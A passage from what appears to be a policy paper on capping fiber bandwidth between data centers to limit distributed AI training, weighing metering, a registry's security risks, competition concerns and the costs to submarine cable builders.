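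Mixed traffic is a more practical difficulty. The fiber between Company A's campuses may carry backups, customers' files and users' text along with gradients. At 500 Gbit/s, the link can move 5,400 terabytes a day in each direction, enough for about 4,000 copies of DeepSeek-R1. That is plenty for a site that only does AI, but a campus that also hosts an ordinary cloud business could need several terabits per second for work unrelated to training.

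Such a company could put its AI chips on a separate network and let the authority meter only that network. Scher and Thiergart think governments could limit the bandwidth around a group of chips with minor changes to existing technology and without seeing a company's code, though inspectors would need physical access. Inspectors would also have to check that no cable joined the AI network to the unmetered one. This is more intrusive than metering the fiber where it enters the building, and the company would have to pay for the separation.

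Al Ramiah and colleagues consider interconnect bandwidth too complex and variable to be the main trigger for a pause in AI development, and suggest using it for secondary checks. They were discussing how to judge a system's capacity to train models, which depends on much more than one cable. But their doubt is still a good reason not to treat a link below 500 Gbit/s as proof that nobody is training across it.

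A register of links would also be valuable to spies and saboteurs, since it would show where the most important data centers connect and which fibers they depend on. INCOMPAS raises a related concern about competitors, arguing that cable owners required to supervise their customers would see confidential information about firms they compete with. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, however, wants cable owners to collect much of that information for security reasons.

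Direct filing would solve the competition problem, because Company B could send its declaration to the regulator without the cable's owners seeing it. The danger from spies is harder to remove, because the regulator needs the details. It could keep exact routes in one database and data rates in another, and give few people access to both. The FCC already withholds sensitive route details from the public. A thief who got into both databases would still learn more than from any single company's files, which is a drawback of the cap.

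Cable builders fear delay. The Chamber of Commerce warned in 2025 that the FCC's proposals created "substantial uncertainty" for companies that invest heavily in cables, and NTIA (2025) asked the FCC to use the same proceeding to streamline licensing. INCOMPAS says the FCC vastly underestimates what its newer proposals would cost and wants it to see how the rules already adopted work before adding more. Spending on submarine cables may reach $4 billion a year in the late 2020s, about twice the recent level, according to a TeleGeography estimate cited in the FCC's draft.

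A cap could leave the approval process for new cables unchanged, because its duties would apply only to terminal equipment that serves an AI data center. A builder could lay any number of fiber pairs without having to show how fast they would run. The FCC could also issue a public notice, as INCOMPAS suggested, to answer INCOMPAS's questions about who needs a license and from what date.

The effect on demand would be harder to avoid. A modern fiber pair can carry about 20 Tbit/s, so a link capped at 500 Gbit/s would use 2.5% of one pair. Without a cap, Companies B and C might have paid for a large share of a new cable so they could train models together. With so little capacity needed under the cap, a cable that depended on customers like them might never be funded.
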